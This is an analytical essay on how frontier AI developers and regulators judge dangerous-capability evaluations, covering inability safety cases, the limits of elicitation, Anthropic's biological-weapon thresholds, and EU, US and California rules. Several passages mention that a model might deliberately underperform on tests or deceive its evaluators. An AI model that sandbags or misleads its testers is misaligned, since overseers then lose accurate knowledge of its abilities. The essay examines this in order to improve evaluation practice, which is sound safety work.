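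This is a sensible rule for models that are weak at everything. The best objection is that a low score can have causes other than weakness, such as refusals, a format the model handles badly, or training designed to make it fail that benchmark. A developer can partly answer this by using several easy tests of different kinds, since any one of these causes is less likely to explain low scores on all of them.

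The bigger difficulty is that leading models no longer get low scores. In June 2025, Ho and Berg already agreed with the company that nobody could rule out serious biological risk from Anthropic's newest model. Their rule can still reassure an official about a small or old model, but it mostly gives the ambiguous answer for a leading one.

#### A structured case for inability

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation companies have used safety cases for years. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could write one for cyberattack. The template is for an *inability* case, an argument that the model can't do the harm even without safeguards.

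The template starts with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. One branch concerns a technical non-expert who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer picks two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them, to support the claim that the model doesn't raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer must also show that the challenges predict real performance, that the score for an apprentice is accurate, and that the testers elicited the model's abilities properly.

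Goemans and colleagues want developers to test both people working with the model and automated agents, because an attacker with some skill could build an agent that works better than chatting with the model. They expect testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain.

They also attach *defeaters* to the claims. A defeater is a reason that a claim might be false despite the evidence, such as that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on. Writing defeaters down gives a reviewer specific problems to check for.

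Goemans and colleagues address the problem of many routes by advising developers to identify the relevant threats and test at least the "easiest" ones, which require the least sophisticated abilities. If a model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. Testing the easiest threat is then like testing a step that all the routes share, so the developer needs one good judgment instead of one for each route.

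This works only if the same things are easy for models as for people, and often they aren't. A version of GPT-5.5 outscored expert virologists but sometimes indented its code wrongly. The best reply to this objection is to rank the threats by how older models performed on them, which would at least use evidence about models. A new training method could still change that ranking.

Two features of the template limit what it can show about a whole domain. The first is how it handles novel attacks, which are unlike any seen before. Goemans and colleagues accept that nobody may be able to list these in advance, so they rely on monitoring the model after release and on a plan for taking it offline quickly. They concede that harm might come faster than the response, that companies have strong reasons not to withdraw a product, and that monitoring may not work in time for a model anyone can download.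 So even their claim about the whole domain depends on evidence that no test before release can provide.

The second limitation is that the template treats each supported claim as simply true. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this, and they avoid a numerical risk threshold because they think nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. But without numbers, the template doesn't show how doubts about the separate routes accumulate. A chart with ten well-supported boxes looks the same whether the developer is 95% or 99.5% sure of each. The template also depends on several acceptable risks adding up to an acceptable total, which someone would have to check.

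#### No upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. If a model hacks into a test network, it has that ability. If it fails, testers have no principled way to know whether they got its best performance. Someone may later find better tools, or the model may learn a missing skill from examples in its instructions.

Barnett and Thiergart hold that failing an evaluation isn't, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. That leaves room for other evidence about the model, so an evaluator could still conclude that a model too weak to write a working program can't carry out a cyberattack.

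The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find the ability if it existed. Suppose an official initially thinks there is an even chance that a model can do a dangerous task. If testers would find such an ability nine times out of ten, their failure to find it lowers the chance to about 9%. If they would find it only three times out of ten, the chance is still about 41%. In effect, Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

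Goemans and colleagues propose accounting for some of this uncertainty with a safety margin, setting the threshold well below the level that would be dangerous. A margin can help, but it may have to be very large. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose about 14-fold with better software. If the danger level were 50%, a developer would have to set the threshold at about 3.5% to allow for another increase of that size.

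Barnett and Thiergart also concede that a developer worried about misuse by human attackers doesn't need to find the limit of a model's ability. The testers need only be better than the attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model and at thinking of ways to use it. The testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. They lose much of this advantage if someone steals the model or the company publishes it.

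Under those conditions, testers can probably outdo amateurs, but a state with specialists and money might outdo the testers. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluations at the time didn't meet the standard even for misuse, and that they very probably missed important threats. Elicitation has improved since then, but the standard still seems right. It implies that a claim that a model can't do something should specify the kind of attacker it assumes.

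They are much more pessimistic about models that act on their own. Testers would then have to match what the model could do with its own abilities, and the model might deliberately underperform. Extra training can bring out a hidden skill if people have examples of the task, but nobody has examples of an attack that only the model has thought of.

A pass is also weaker evidence about the next model than about the present one. Developers look for *precursors*, abilities that they expect a model to show before it becomes dangerous. This works only if the precursors come first, and early enough for developers to detect them in the next round of tests. Barnett and Thiergart point out that one improvement in training could produce the precursor and the dangerous ability together.

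#### Declaring the assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers list and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review the justifications, and developers would publish them where that is safe. If developers couldn't justify the assumptions for a high-risk system, they would have to stop developing it.

The obvious objection to the last part is that a regulator who applied it strictly could halt a lot of work on models that turned out to be harmless, since Barnett and Thiergart themselves think some of the assumptions about autonomous models are impossible to justify at present. Their best reply is that the alternative is to continue without knowing whether the models are harmless. An official who rejects the halt can still require the list of assumptions. Goemans and colleagues' template would produce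 much of that list, so the critics and defenders of inability cases agree more about disclosure than about what to do when the evidence is weak.

### From "ruled out" to "cannot rule out"

Developers' claims have changed as their models have improved. Ho and Berg report that Claude 3 Opus didn't meet even Anthropic's most conservative thresholds for biological risk. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 safeguards are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

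Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers trials with people, expert testing and automated tasks. After these, the company could not rule out that the model could give this level of help, but it didn't claim that the model could. It called the safeguards "precautionary and provisional".

A developer who rules out a risk because of a pass needs all five premises, while one who admits that the risk is possible and adds safeguards has to show instead that the safeguards work. Adding safeguards is a good response to an ambiguous result because it doesn't treat a failure to prove danger as proof of safety.

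Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. The table shows its decisions.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3: significant help for people with basic technical training | Unable to rule it out |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-1: similar help with known chemical or biological weapons | Treated as crossed, as a precaution |
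| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons | Judged not crossed, with some uncertainty |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | CB-2 | Judged not crossed |

The evidence on CB-1 was fairly clear. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the model "may" cross the threshold and applied the matching protections.

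For CB-2, Anthropic still claims that the model is unable to reach the threshold, which it defines by the scarce expertise that it regards as the main barrier to developing new weapons. The argument relies on a step that every route to a new weapon is assumed to share. If every route needs a world-leading specialist and the model can't replace one, a team without such a specialist can't complete any of them. This conclusion depends on the assumption that lack of this expertise is what holds such teams back.

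The test results on that point are mixed. Experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, and none gave it a 4, which means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

In another exercise, five teams, each with a biologist and an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease expert on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the experts, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. This is some evidence that the model can replace expertise, although the sample was very small and planning a defense is a different task from developing a weapon.

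Anthropic based its decision on weaknesses that reviewers saw in the model's work. The model had few new ideas, judged strategy poorly, and made mistakes that only a knowledgeable user would catch, such as scaling errors of a factor of ten or more. These reasons are plausible, but they depend on the opinions of a small group of experts, and poor judgment is harder to measure than accuracy on a set of questions.

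The next model's results raised the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that no team's plan had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that the model hadn't crossed CB-2, but argued that Anthropic should state what higher number would have changed its decision. Without that number, readers can't tell whether the model passed easily or narrowly.

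Anthropic was also cautious with this model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the general public gets Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards.

Some of Anthropic's results, like OpenAI's on critical cyber capabilities, are neither a pass nor a failure. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and the model's score fell in the range for a higher level of concern. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people.

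Anthropic has also begun to state its premises. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's case about misaligned models as eight numbered claims, including that its threat modeling is sufficient. The report lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. This resembles the list that Barnett and Thiergart asked for, though it concerns models that act on their own, not weapons.

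The same report describes how Anthropic updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. This record is useful because a pass may mean something different after the threshold changes. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification, and that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily distinguish a reasonable update from a lower standard.

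### What the EU and the US ask for

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers the code's chapter on safety and security the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test leading models. The chapter's chairs say on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act that they drafted it assuming only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it.

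Some of the Code's provisions are relevant to several of the five premises. The Code lists four risks that need particular attention: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that developers must write scenarios of how each risk they identify could occur in the real world. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, developers also commit to running evaluations that target each risk, using their risk modeling to design those evaluations, and bringing in independent evaluators.

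The Code is stricter about elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code requires developers to use at least state-of-the-art methods, guard against models that deceive their testers, and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. This is close to Barnett and Thiergart's standard for misuse.

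The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also allows for Ho and Berg's rule about easy tests, since it lets a developer use a less advanced method if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. A weak model's very low score might qualify. The exception is probably of little use for a leading model that can pass most easy tests.

These provisions go partway toward requiring evidence of coverage. A developer who follows them will have a list of scenarios and some tests for each risk, which is much of what a blueprint requires. But the provisions don't require a table showing which steps of which scenarios the tests cover. A developer could write a scenario in which an attacker has to acquire equipment, test only laboratory knowledge, and never point out the mismatch.

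The American framework, which follows from an executive order of June 2, 2026, is narrower, and its tests are classified. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), federal agencies set a threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have reached it.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that developers may, but don't have to, give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that the White House had invited developers to discuss how to carry out the finished framework but hadn't confirmed which of them would take part.

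Stanciuc reports that the framework tests only hacking, so a model could do well under it without anyone having examined whether it helps with biological weapons. Within cybersecurity, the government designs the tests, and outsiders can't see whether they cover the domain. Even the developer may not find out. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the government will share results only "as appropriate" and that the order doesn't define the standard for designating a model. The published terms don't require the agencies to have a test blueprint, though they may well have an excellent one.

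California takes a third approach. According to Stelling and colleagues, its law SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. The coverage this secures depends on what the company promised, and a company that promises to run "appropriate" evaluations hasn't promised much about which routes they will cover.

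### Three claims from one result

Suppose a company's staff write 60 tasks on moving between computers inside a network, and a model fails all of them. The company could describe this result in at least three ways.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "With these tools and time limits, the model completed none of our 60 tasks on moving through a network." | Records of the runs, the number of attempts, and a check that refusals and broken software don't explain the failures. |
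| "The model can't get a beginner through any of the ten routes to data theft in our threat model." | All of the above, plus evidence that every one of those routes needs this step, that failing the tasks predicts failing at real networks, that the testers got more from the model than a beginner could, and that the threshold is right for beginners. |
| "The model gives attackers no dangerous help with cyberattack." | All of the above for every kind of attacker and every route, plus a search for missing routes by independent experts, an estimate of how likely it is that all the routes are closed together, and a way to detect new attacks and withdraw the model after release. |

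The company can make the first claim once it has checked its records. To support the second, it could ask outside experts whether anyone could steal the data without moving through the network, and try the tasks with people who match the attacker. A second team could also write new tasks for the same step.

The third claim would overstate this result, however carefully the staff wrote the 60 tasks, because someone can shut down a website by flooding it with traffic from outside, without entering the network.
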